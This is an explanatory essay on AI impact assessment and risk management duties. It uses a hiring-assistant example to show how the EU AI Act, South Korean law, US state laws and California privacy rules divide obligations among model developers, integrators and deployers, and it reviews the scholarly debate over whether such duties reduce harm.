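# Impact assessments and risk management duties in AI regulation: whether they reduce harm, and who should carry them

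## What the duties are and how they could reduce harm

Many laws on artificial intelligence require companies to study how an AI system might harm people, decide what to do about it, and keep a written record of both. These requirements are called process duties because they make a company follow a procedure but don't specify how safe the system must be. Supporters expect companies that have to look for harm to find and prevent some of it, while critics expect the duties to produce little more than paperwork.

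The question is harder for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Suppose an employer buys a hiring assistant from a software firm, and the assistant ranks applicants by sending each application to a language model that a third company trained. If the model ranks equally qualified people differently depending on their names, the employer is the one turning people away, but it did not make the model and probably cannot change it.

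### Who builds, decides and sees what

The company that trains the general-purpose model is the developer. The software firm is the integrator, because it builds a product on someone else's model. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. (EU law calls the developer the provider of the model, and usually treats the integrator as the provider of the resulting system.) In the hiring example the work divides roughly like this:

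| Company | What it builds | What it decides | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The language model | Training data and methods; when to release a new version | The model's internals and its own test results, but rarely who applied or who got the job |
| Integrator | The hiring assistant: the instructions to the model, the scoring format, the screens | Which model to use and what part of an application to send it | Its own product and its customers' complaints, but the model only from outside |
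| Deployer | Little beyond the job advert and the hiring procedure | Whether to use the tool, for which jobs, and how far to trust the ranking | Applicants, rankings and hires, but usually neither the instructions nor the model |

The division mattered less for older AI systems, which each did one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the developer of such a system knew its final use and often built it with the customer, so both could foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model may never learn how its customers use it. Some customers also train the model further on their own data, and Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can then cleanly separate each company's contribution to say which one caused the harm.

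### Impact assessment, risk assessment, risk management

An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system may affect people and what the company will do about it, normally done before the system is used. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) traces the practice to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which also applied to private projects that needed federal money or permits. Selbst gives the algorithmic version two aims: to make builders think about harm while the system is still easy to change, and to leave a record of their decisions for courts, regulators and later lawmakers.

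Guidance from ISO (2025), the global standards body, now provides an international template for AI impact assessments. An organisation using it describes the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and model, the places and languages it will work in, the people it affects, the likely benefits and harms, foreseeable misuse, and the measures in response. For the hiring assistant, this would include recording what happens to applicants the model ranks low and whether any human reads their applications.

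A risk assessment is narrower. It identifies possible harms and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, while general business standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under the business definition, an employer could list a discrimination lawsuit as the risk and give little thought to the job applicants.

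A risk management process includes the assessment in a cycle that runs for the life of the system. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into planning (which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable), identifying risks, analysing their likelihood and consequences, judging them against the criteria set in planning, and mitigating them until they are acceptable. Monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout. In practice the three terms overlap. ISO treats an impact assessment as an input to an organisation's wider risk assessment and its management system.

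Audits, safety standards and liability are easy to confuse with these duties. An audit compares an existing system or company with a stated criterion, and an outsider often carries it out. A bias audit, for instance, tests whether a tool selects or scores people from different groups at different rates, and the auditor's job can end with reporting the gap. A safety standard fixes a property that the product must have, such as a maximum error rate. (The ISO document is a "standard" only in the sense that it describes a procedure.) Liability applies after the harm, when an injured person sues, whereas a duty to assess applies before anyone is harmed. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants,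 women and older workers.

### Three ways to write a rule

Process duties are a form of management-based regulation, which existed long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity to which they apply. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and prescribe a technique. Performance-based rules apply to the output, and prescribe a result. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, and require the firm to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, but let it choose the controls.

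For the hiring assistant, a technology-based rule might require the integrator to delete names before the model reads an application. A performance-based rule might cap the difference between groups' selection rates. A management-based rule would require the companies to look for such differences, write down what they will do about them, and follow up.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of regulation depends on how easily the government can measure the outcome and how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. In their view, regulators should prescribe the result when outcomes are easy to measure. Prescribing a technique can work when firms are alike and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, the regulator knows much less than the firms do, so it makes sense to have the firms do the analysis.

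Food safety is a clear example of these duties. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring each meat and poultry plant to map its process, identify the hazards at every step, find the points where it can control them and set its own limit for each point. The plant must then monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

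The rule is supposed to reduce harm by making firms search for problems. A company may never look for a problem, even one it could fix cheaply, because it expects the search to cost more than it would gain. Coglianese and Lazer argue that once the law requires the search, the company may find changes that benefit both itself and the public. Other changes will be a net cost to the company, and for those the regulator may have to require action as well as analysis.

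In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this argument to AI. They class both AI impact assessments and the EU AI Act's requirement for a "continuous iterative process" of risk management as management-based rules. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too fast for one list of techniques or one uniform test to cover them all. For example, banning racial variables does not stop a model from learning to discriminate through postcodes. But they accept performance tests for narrow uses, such as AI-assisted car brakes.

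Hiring is hard to place in this scheme. An employer can count how many people from each group its tool puts forward, so a rule about results is at least conceivable for the deployer. But the developer's model also writes code and children's stories, and no single number would measure the results of all those uses. The case for management-based rules therefore looks stronger for developers than for deployers, at least when an employer can count the harm.

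### Five conditions

An assessment reduces harm only if it is done, finds the hazard, reaches someone who can fix it, gives that person a reason to fix it, and is checked. The name effect is a useful example for illustrating these conditions because researchers have measured it.

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models on pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. Each model processed 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" only to the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only to the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up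 to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

Other work agrees only in part. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants and let them decline to choose. Most models declined in fewer than 90% of the pairs that carried demographic signals. When forced to choose, models picked White men least often, though GPT-5 chose almost evenly. But *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment in which several models gave lower scores to Black men's names. So the hazard is real, usually small, and varies by model.

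The first possibility is that nobody does the assessment. The employer may not know that a law covers it, or may accept the software firm's assurances as enough. The software keeps ranking applicants, who are unlikely to notice a problem because each sees only one rejection.

Any assessment of the tool has to use a test that can find the hazard. The usual test is the correspondence audit, which compares how a selection process treats matched applications that differ only in a signal such as a name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls it the gold standard for causal claims, but too expensive to repeat every time someone retrains a model. Skipping the repeat is risky because the bias can change between models. Gao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and found a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names in the oldest, 0.61 points in favour of Black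 names in the next, and no significant gap in the newest. An employer who relied on an assessment of the oldest model would therefore be wrong about both later ones.

A test can also miss bias by measuring the wrong thing. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the name. The facts stayed largely stable, but the sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job sometimes shifted with the name, mostly in a small share of extreme cases and in no consistent direction between groups. An audit that compares group averages could miss these shifts entirely, even though an individual applicant would have had a worse write-up because of a name. Model outputs also vary with the phrasing of the instructions, according to *Can AI Judge You?*, which reports that ties and order effects can be as large as the demographic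 effects under study. Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three sets of instructions, so it is not clear how much phrasing matters for hiring in particular.

Suppose the employer runs a good test and finds the gap. It can stop using the tool or tell its recruiters to rely less on the ranking, but it cannot retrain the model. The integrator might rewrite the instructions or switch to another model, and the developer could change the model itself, but only if they learn of the finding. If the finding stays in the employer's compliance file, the model will keep ranking some applicants lower because of their names.

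Someone who can fix the problem still needs a reason to, because retraining costs money, and so does dropping a product in the middle of a hiring round. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless regulators make them take public goals seriously. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that they describe puts little such pressure on firms, since it requires them to plan reductions but not to follow the plan, and it keeps the plans from the public. Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to interfere with early, honest thinking about harm. An employer might reasonably worry, for example, that a written finding of bias will be used in a later lawsuit.

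Checking matters because the company doing the assessment usually has an interest in the result. A conscientious firm may fix the gap without oversight, but a legal duty exists mostly for firms that would not. Without a check, an employer can test nothing and file an assessment that reports no problems, or an integrator can announce a fix that does not work. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators see the documents and that outside auditors review the plans. Selbst doubts that private assessors would solve much of the problem, since their income would depend on the companies they assess.

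The duties reduce harm in this way only if all five conditions hold. To illustrate, if each one held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, all five would hold in about one case in three. Real conditions are not independent (a company that expects a check is more likely to do the work properly), so the true figure could be much better or worse. The duties could also reduce harm more slowly without meeting all five conditions. Selbst argues that regulators can learn from the records how harm arises even when many firms comply badly, and better rules may follow.

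### The company that sees the harm and the company that can fix it

A meat plant almost always meets the third condition, because the company that finds the bacteria also runs the production line. In the hiring example, finding the harm and fixing it may fall to different companies. If the law puts the duty on the deployer, here the employer, the company closest to the applicants does the assessment and sees the harm, but it may be unable to change the model and have no remedy except to stop using the tool. If the law puts the duty on the developer, the assessor has the most control over the model but knows the least about the job and may not see how the tool is used.

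Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, and that law generally hesitates to blame the maker of a general tool, such as a telephone, for what people do with it. But they do not think developers should escape responsibility, because there are few of them and they keep control of core components that everyone downstream relies on.

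The size of the gap depends on the hazard. The name effect is one of the easier hazards to detect. Gao and colleagues measured it in fourteen models without any employer's help, and a developer could do the same before release. Other effects appear only in particular jobs. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the differences between groups shrank or reversed for one sales position that required German. A developer that tested only on software engineering jobs would have missed this.

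## Which laws impose the duties, and on whom

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives each company in the hiring example different duties. The integrator must run a risk management process for the hiring assistant. The employer must follow the integrator's instructions, supervise the tool and report problems. The developer must document its model for the firms that build on it, but must assess the model's risks only if the model is among the most capable. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds a fourth role, the fine-tuner, which trains an existing model further.

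Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the integrator's and the employer's duties to December 2027. The developer's duties already apply.

### Why the hiring assistant is high-risk

The Act's main process duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its purpose. The annex, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of an automated job matching and ranking tool, which fairly describes the hiring assistant.

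Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, but a tool that affects which applicants an employer sees is unlikely to qualify. In one example, the European Commission concludes that the exemption does not cover a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. Adding a recruiter to the process does little to help a tool qualify because, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as relevant only where it helps to show that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or corrective.

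### The integrator's risk management process

As the provider of the hiring assistant, the integrator must carry out the risk management process set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 9*. It first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the assistant as intended. It then estimates those risks and the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting every applicant below a certain score without reading their applications. It must also evaluate any further risks that emerge from data on systems already in use. Finally, it adopts measures to address the risks it has found.

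Under Article 9, the integrator should also first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risk that remains, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the name effect, that would probably mean deleting names or choosing a different model before relying on a warning in the manual.

The integrator must test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. But the article sets no thresholds itself, so one integrator could decide that a gap of one percentage point between groups is too much, and another could allow five. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges it, so the integrator initially decides. Other laws still apply to the result, so an employer cannot defend unlawful discrimination by pointing to a threshold in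 its supplier's file.

Paragraph 3 limits the whole process to risks that the system's design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. An integrator might argue that a bias inside someone else's model falls outside this limit. The argument looks weak for the name effect, because the integrator picks the model and decides what to send it. It would be stronger for a fault that every available model shares and no change to the product can work around.

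EU data protection law also complicates testing on real applicants, because it restricts the use of data on ethnicity and other sensitive characteristics. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union's amending regulation extends this permission to deployers and model developers. A company can rely on it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Under the regulation, the permission does not oblige model developers or deployers, such as the employer, to look for bias.

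### When an employer becomes a provider

An employer can end up with the integrator's duties without having built anything. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. (A contract can allocate the duties differently in the case of rebranding.)

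Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. Suppose a small employer pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, instead of buying a hiring assistant. The chatbot becomes high-risk because the employer has given it a purpose on the Annex III list. The employer is now the provider of a high-risk system and owes a full risk management process, including tests before use. Few small firms are likely to notice that they have taken on these duties.

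The company that first sold the system then stops being its provider but must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, it must supply, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. None of this applies if the original company has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could probably meet that condition with a sentence in its terms of use. An employer who ignored that sentence would then have the provider's duties but no right under this article to the information needed to carry them out.

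Article 25 also requires the integrator and the developer to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other assistance the integrator will get. This assistance must be enough for full compliance with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank study from the month before the amendment, describes the rule as covering suppliers of AI systems, tools, services and components. The amended wording also names AI models, which removes any doubt that the rule covers the developer. The amendment also lets authorities fine companies for breaching this duty.

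This agreement is the most useful part of the Act for meeting the third of the five conditions, that a finding reaches someone who can fix the problem. It gives the integrator a legal claim on the developer's help. But the claim covers what the integrator needs for its own compliance, and Article 25 does not oblige a developer to retrain a model because one customer has found a bias in it. CERRE cautions that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

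### What the employer owes

An employer that buys the hiring assistant and uses it as sold remains a deployer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the employer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

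Monitoring is the duty that matters most for the name effect. If the employer has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must stop using it and inform both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale. A finding of bias should therefore reach the integrator, though Article 26 does not require anyone to pass it on to the developer.

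The weakness is in the monitoring that comes first. The employer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may never have a reason to suspect anything unless those instructions call for comparing rankings across groups. Even if it made that comparison, a single employer that fills ten posts a year would have too few applicants to see a gap of two percentage points.

Many employers must carry out an impact assessment under data protection law, although Article 26 of the AI Act does not require one. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment before they use systematic, extensive and automated evaluation of people to make decisions that seriously affect them. Ranking job applicants will often meet these conditions. The AI Act adds only that the deployer must use the information supplied by the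 provider when it writes that assessment.

### Which deployers must assess fundamental rights

The Act's own impact assessment for deployers, the fundamental rights impact assessment, does not apply to most private employers. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens nurses with the hiring assistant must write one, but a supermarket chain that screens cashiers with the same product need not, however many applications it receives.

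The assessment describes how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system. It identifies the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them and the arrangements for human oversight. It also sets out what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This duty is weaker than the integrator's because Article 9 requires measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, whereas Article 27 requires a plan in case the harm occurs and sets no level of risk at which the deployer must not use the system.

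The deployer must finish the assessment before first use and update it when something changes. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider, which saves work but could mean that the hospital files the integrator's view of the risks. The deployer must send the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require approval before the system is used. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of their data protection assessment.

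### What the developer owes

Developers of most general-purpose models must document them but have no duty to assess the risks of downstream uses. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires technical documentation, including test results, which the authorities can request. Developers must also give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to have a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations, though developers can withhold trade secrets. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

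A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters does not owe the two sets of documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. On paper, the written agreement under Article 25 fills part of this gap, because that article's open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models. But an integrator can download an open model without contacting its developer, so it isn't obvious how the two would sign an agreement.

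Developers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes capabilities at that level if training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They can rely on an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

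Whether hiring bias counts as a systemic risk is debatable. The definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale along the value chain, and bias in a model behind hundreds of hiring products would fit that well. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The name effect does not seem specific to those capabilities, since Gao and colleagues found it in an older model but not in some more capable ones. A developer could reasonably read Article 55 as not covering hiring bias, in which case no article would require it to test for that bias before release.

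The duties in the hiring example therefore fall as follows:

| Company | Main duties under the AI Act | Must it assess risks under the Act? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Documentation, information for integrators, copyright policy, training summary (Article 53) | No | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security (Article 55) | Yes, systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |
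| Integrator | Risk management and testing (Article 9); written agreement with the developer, which binds both (Article 25) | Yes, risks of the hiring assistant | 2 December 2027 |
| Ordinary private employer | Oversight, monitoring, logs, notices and reports (Article 26) | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Public employer or private provider of public services | The same, plus a fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Yes, risks of its own use | 2 December 2027 |
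| Employer that makes a general chatbot rank applicants | The provider's duties, including Article 9 | Yes, risks of the system it has created | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model, and national authorities supervise the hiring assistant and the employer. If the developer sold its own hiring assistant, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product.

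### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards for how companies should comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

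The rest of the Act kept its general start date of 2 August 2026. Its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since then, but providers whose systems for generating synthetic content were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to make their output identifiable. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendments did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. So at the end of 2026, the model developer is the only company in the hiring example with duties in force under the articles in the table.

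Some hiring tools may remain exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that type and model before that date. An integrator that launches its assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without a risk management process. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

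How long products stay exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital mentions replacing the underlying language model, although Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this alone can shift or remove a bias. If a replacement does count, few products will stay exempt for long, since integrators change models often. The rule could also encourage integrators to keep an old and possibly worse model to preserve their exemption.

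### South Korea

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It binds companies that develop and supply AI, and companies that use a developer's AI to offer products or services to others. The second group is closer to the integrator than to the EU's deployers. An employer that only uses a hiring assistant it has bought appears to be a "user" under the act, with no risk management duty.

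The act's "high-impact" uses include hiring, loan decisions and several uses in health care, transport and public services. A company that supplies high-impact AI must run a risk management plan, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible.

Companies need only make an effort to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and public bodies are to give preference to products that have been assessed. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations have a separate duty to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

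### US state laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. None of the three laws imposes duties on integrators or deployers.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment, including the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million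 per violation.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A biased hiring assistant could turn away thousands of people without falling under the law. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, mentions fundamental rights.

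New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to do so. The audits are relevant to the fifth condition, that somebody checks the assessment.

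### California's privacy rules

California regulates deployers through its privacy law instead. Its regulations on risk assessments and automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to companies that do business in California and either exceed a revenue threshold of about $26.6 million a year or deal in personal data on a large scale. Job applicants and employees have the same protection as customers.

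A company must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for significant decisions about people, including decisions about hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and health care. The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against its possible harms, including discrimination, and describes the safeguards. In the hiring example, this duty falls on the private employer, which owes no impact assessment under the EU's AI Act.

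Human review matters much more here than in the EU. The rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. If a recruiter understands the ranking, considers it together with other information and has the authority to depart from it, the employer does not need an assessment on this ground. The employer may still need one for another reason, such as using sensitive personal data.

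Companies must complete the assessment by 31 December 2027 for processing that started before 2026 and continues. They must assess new processing before it begins. By 1 April 2028 they must send the state privacy agency summary information about their 2026 and 2027 assessments and a formal statement that they carried them out. The agency can ask for the full reports. Separate duties start on 1 January 2027, requiring companies to notify people about automated decisions, explain them and in some cases offer an opt-out.

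The regulations also require a business that supplies such technology for significant decisions to give its customer the facts needed for the assessment. This would help an employer that knows little about its hiring assistant. The requirement applies readily to the integrator, but less clearly to a developer that supplied only a general-purpose model and never dealt with the employer.

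## The case for process duties and the case that they produce only paperwork

Nearly every duty described so far requires a company to examine its own system. The integrator looks for bias in its own hiring assistant, and in California the employer weighs the harms of a tool it wants to use. Supporters of this arrangement say nobody else knows enough to do the work. Critics object that the company then also decides what counts as a harm and how hard to look for it, and Selbst thinks both sides are right.

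### Why supporters want companies to assess themselves

Selbst argues that impact assessments are most useful when nobody yet knows a project's effects, the people who could find out have little incentive to, and the public has no other way to get the information. Hiring software fits this description. The integrator knows what instructions it gives the model and which versions it tried and dropped. A regulator sees only the finished product, and a rejected applicant sees even less. A regulator that wrote detailed rules today would be guessing which design choices cause harm.

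An assessment before launch also happens while the design is still easy to change. Selbst cites work that compares bias to technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers take early in a project and that create more work later. Some important choices come very early. A computer cannot measure who would be a good employee, so the builders of a traditional hiring tool pick something it can predict, such as sales figures, length of stay or performance reviews. Each choice leads to different results for different groups, and performance reviews reflect the biases of the managers who wrote them.

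Selbst also describes Samir Passi and Solon Barocas's six-month study of a data science team at a firm that supplied car dealers with sales leads. The firm wanted to lose fewer dealers. The team redefined this goal as finding better leads, and then as matching each dealer with the right ones. Someone who tested the finished system would see only the last of these goals.

A product built on a language model loses part of this advantage, because the model's developer chose the training data long before the integrator started work. The integrator can still think early about what it controls, such as which qualities it instructs the model to reward.

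Supporters also value open-ended questions, because a rule can only cover harms that its drafters thought of. Selbst contrasts such questions with the questionnaire that Canada's federal government requires of its own agencies. The questionnaire has about 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, and the answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. An agency can pick an option from a menu to report that a third party collected its training data, without explaining why it used the data or what might go wrong. A regulator would learn very little from such answers about how to make the next hiring tool less discriminatory.

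Fixed questions can also miss the main problem. Selbst's example is a satirical paper in which Os Keyes and colleagues imagine an algorithm that picks elderly people to turn into food. The algorithm passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency because none of them covers whether anyone should build it.

The written record could also make existing law work better. Under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, an employer can defend a method that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Selbst argues that these cases depend in practice on whether the employer was at fault. An employer whose tool discriminates less than ordinary interviews will probably win unless someone can show that it unreasonably failed to choose a better tool. An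 applicant cannot know whether the employer compared several products or why it rejected the others, but an assessment duty would make the employer write this down.

Lawmakers could also use the records. If fifty integrators each describe what they tried against name bias and how it turned out, a regulator can compare the results and eventually write a specific rule, even if some of them did the work poorly. Selbst expects each additional report to add less once enough companies have complied, because similar companies run into similar problems.

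### Why critics expect paperwork

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which assessors measure in their place. US environmental assessments, for example, estimate changes in a river's pollutants but not the illnesses or spoiled crops that may follow. Some such substitution is unavoidable, but it gives power to whoever picks the measure. An integrator could report only the average gap between groups, which would hide the rare skewed write-ups that Nghiem and colleagues found.

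Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar is an extreme example. In 2018 the company hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to study its effects on human rights there. Critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked through the standard international list of rights and, under the right to security, recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, their report mentioned genocide twice and never mentioned the refugee crisis.

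The exercise contributed to Facebook's decision to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including the commander-in-chief's. But it was voluntary and came after the violence, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a legal duty to assess a system before launch.

A company also cannot easily tell whether its list of impacts is complete. It would have to compare the list with the harms the system causes, but it learns about those harms through the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular problem the assessor's regress. They think it ends only when an outside body that people regard as legitimate decides what an adequate assessment must cover.

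In a companion paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, the same five researchers (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) report the argument that the effects hardest to predict may be the most important to observe, and that they may only become visible once a system is in use. For example, financial institutions designed credit scores to help them resell debt, but landlords and insurers now use the scores too. An assessment before launch would probably have missed both uses.

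Watkins and colleagues point out that even a complete assessment does not reduce harm by itself, because it only gives someone else the information to act on. Metcalf and colleagues therefore argue that accountability requires a forum, a body that can examine the company's account and order changes. In a voluntary human rights assessment, the company commissions the study and chooses which findings to address, so it acts as its own forum. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill, would have required large companies to assess their systems but let them decide whether to publish the results.

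### When courts accept the paperwork

The critics' most systematic evidence comes from employment law. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist, studied how US employers responded to the ban on discrimination. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they decided for themselves how to comply. They wrote policies, appointed diversity officers and ran training. Managers came to think of discrimination as a risk of being sued, or talked instead about how diversity could raise profits. Eventually judges began to treat the policies and procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, whether or not they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the regulated companies end up defining what the law means.

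*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated simply because it had structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required them to rule on something nobody could observe.

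*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of those employers might have won anyway, and neither study covers impact assessments or AI. But a claim against a US employer over an AI hiring assistant would fall under the same body of law. The plaintiff might be a single rejected applicant, and the cause of the rejection would be hidden inside a model.

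These findings weaken the supporters' argument about records. Supporters expect the records to show that an employer passed over a better tool, but a judge could instead take them as evidence that the employer had been careful. Much would depend on whether the judge reads the assessment or only notes that it exists.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that the same thing is happening in privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and concluded that people mistake training, audits and paper trails for following the law. According to Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Waldman includes impact assessments among these substitutes and calls them "window dressing". Interviews can show how compliance becomes hollow, but they can't establish how often this happens.

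In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman adds that regulators and companies have repeated these exercises so often that they now see them as what privacy law should be, and no longer consider other options. If that is right, a duty that produces only paperwork could be worse than no duty, because it takes the place of a law that might work.

### How Selbst accepts both arguments

Selbst agrees with the critics about incentives but still sees value in the duties. A company's knowledge of its own system makes it the obvious assessor, but also lets it write a vague assessment that an outsider would struggle to challenge. The duty therefore depends on willing cooperation from firms whose main aim is profit. This can fail even when firms act in good faith. Research that Selbst cites found that ethics staff at technology companies were under pressure to adopt only practices that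 did not hurt profits.

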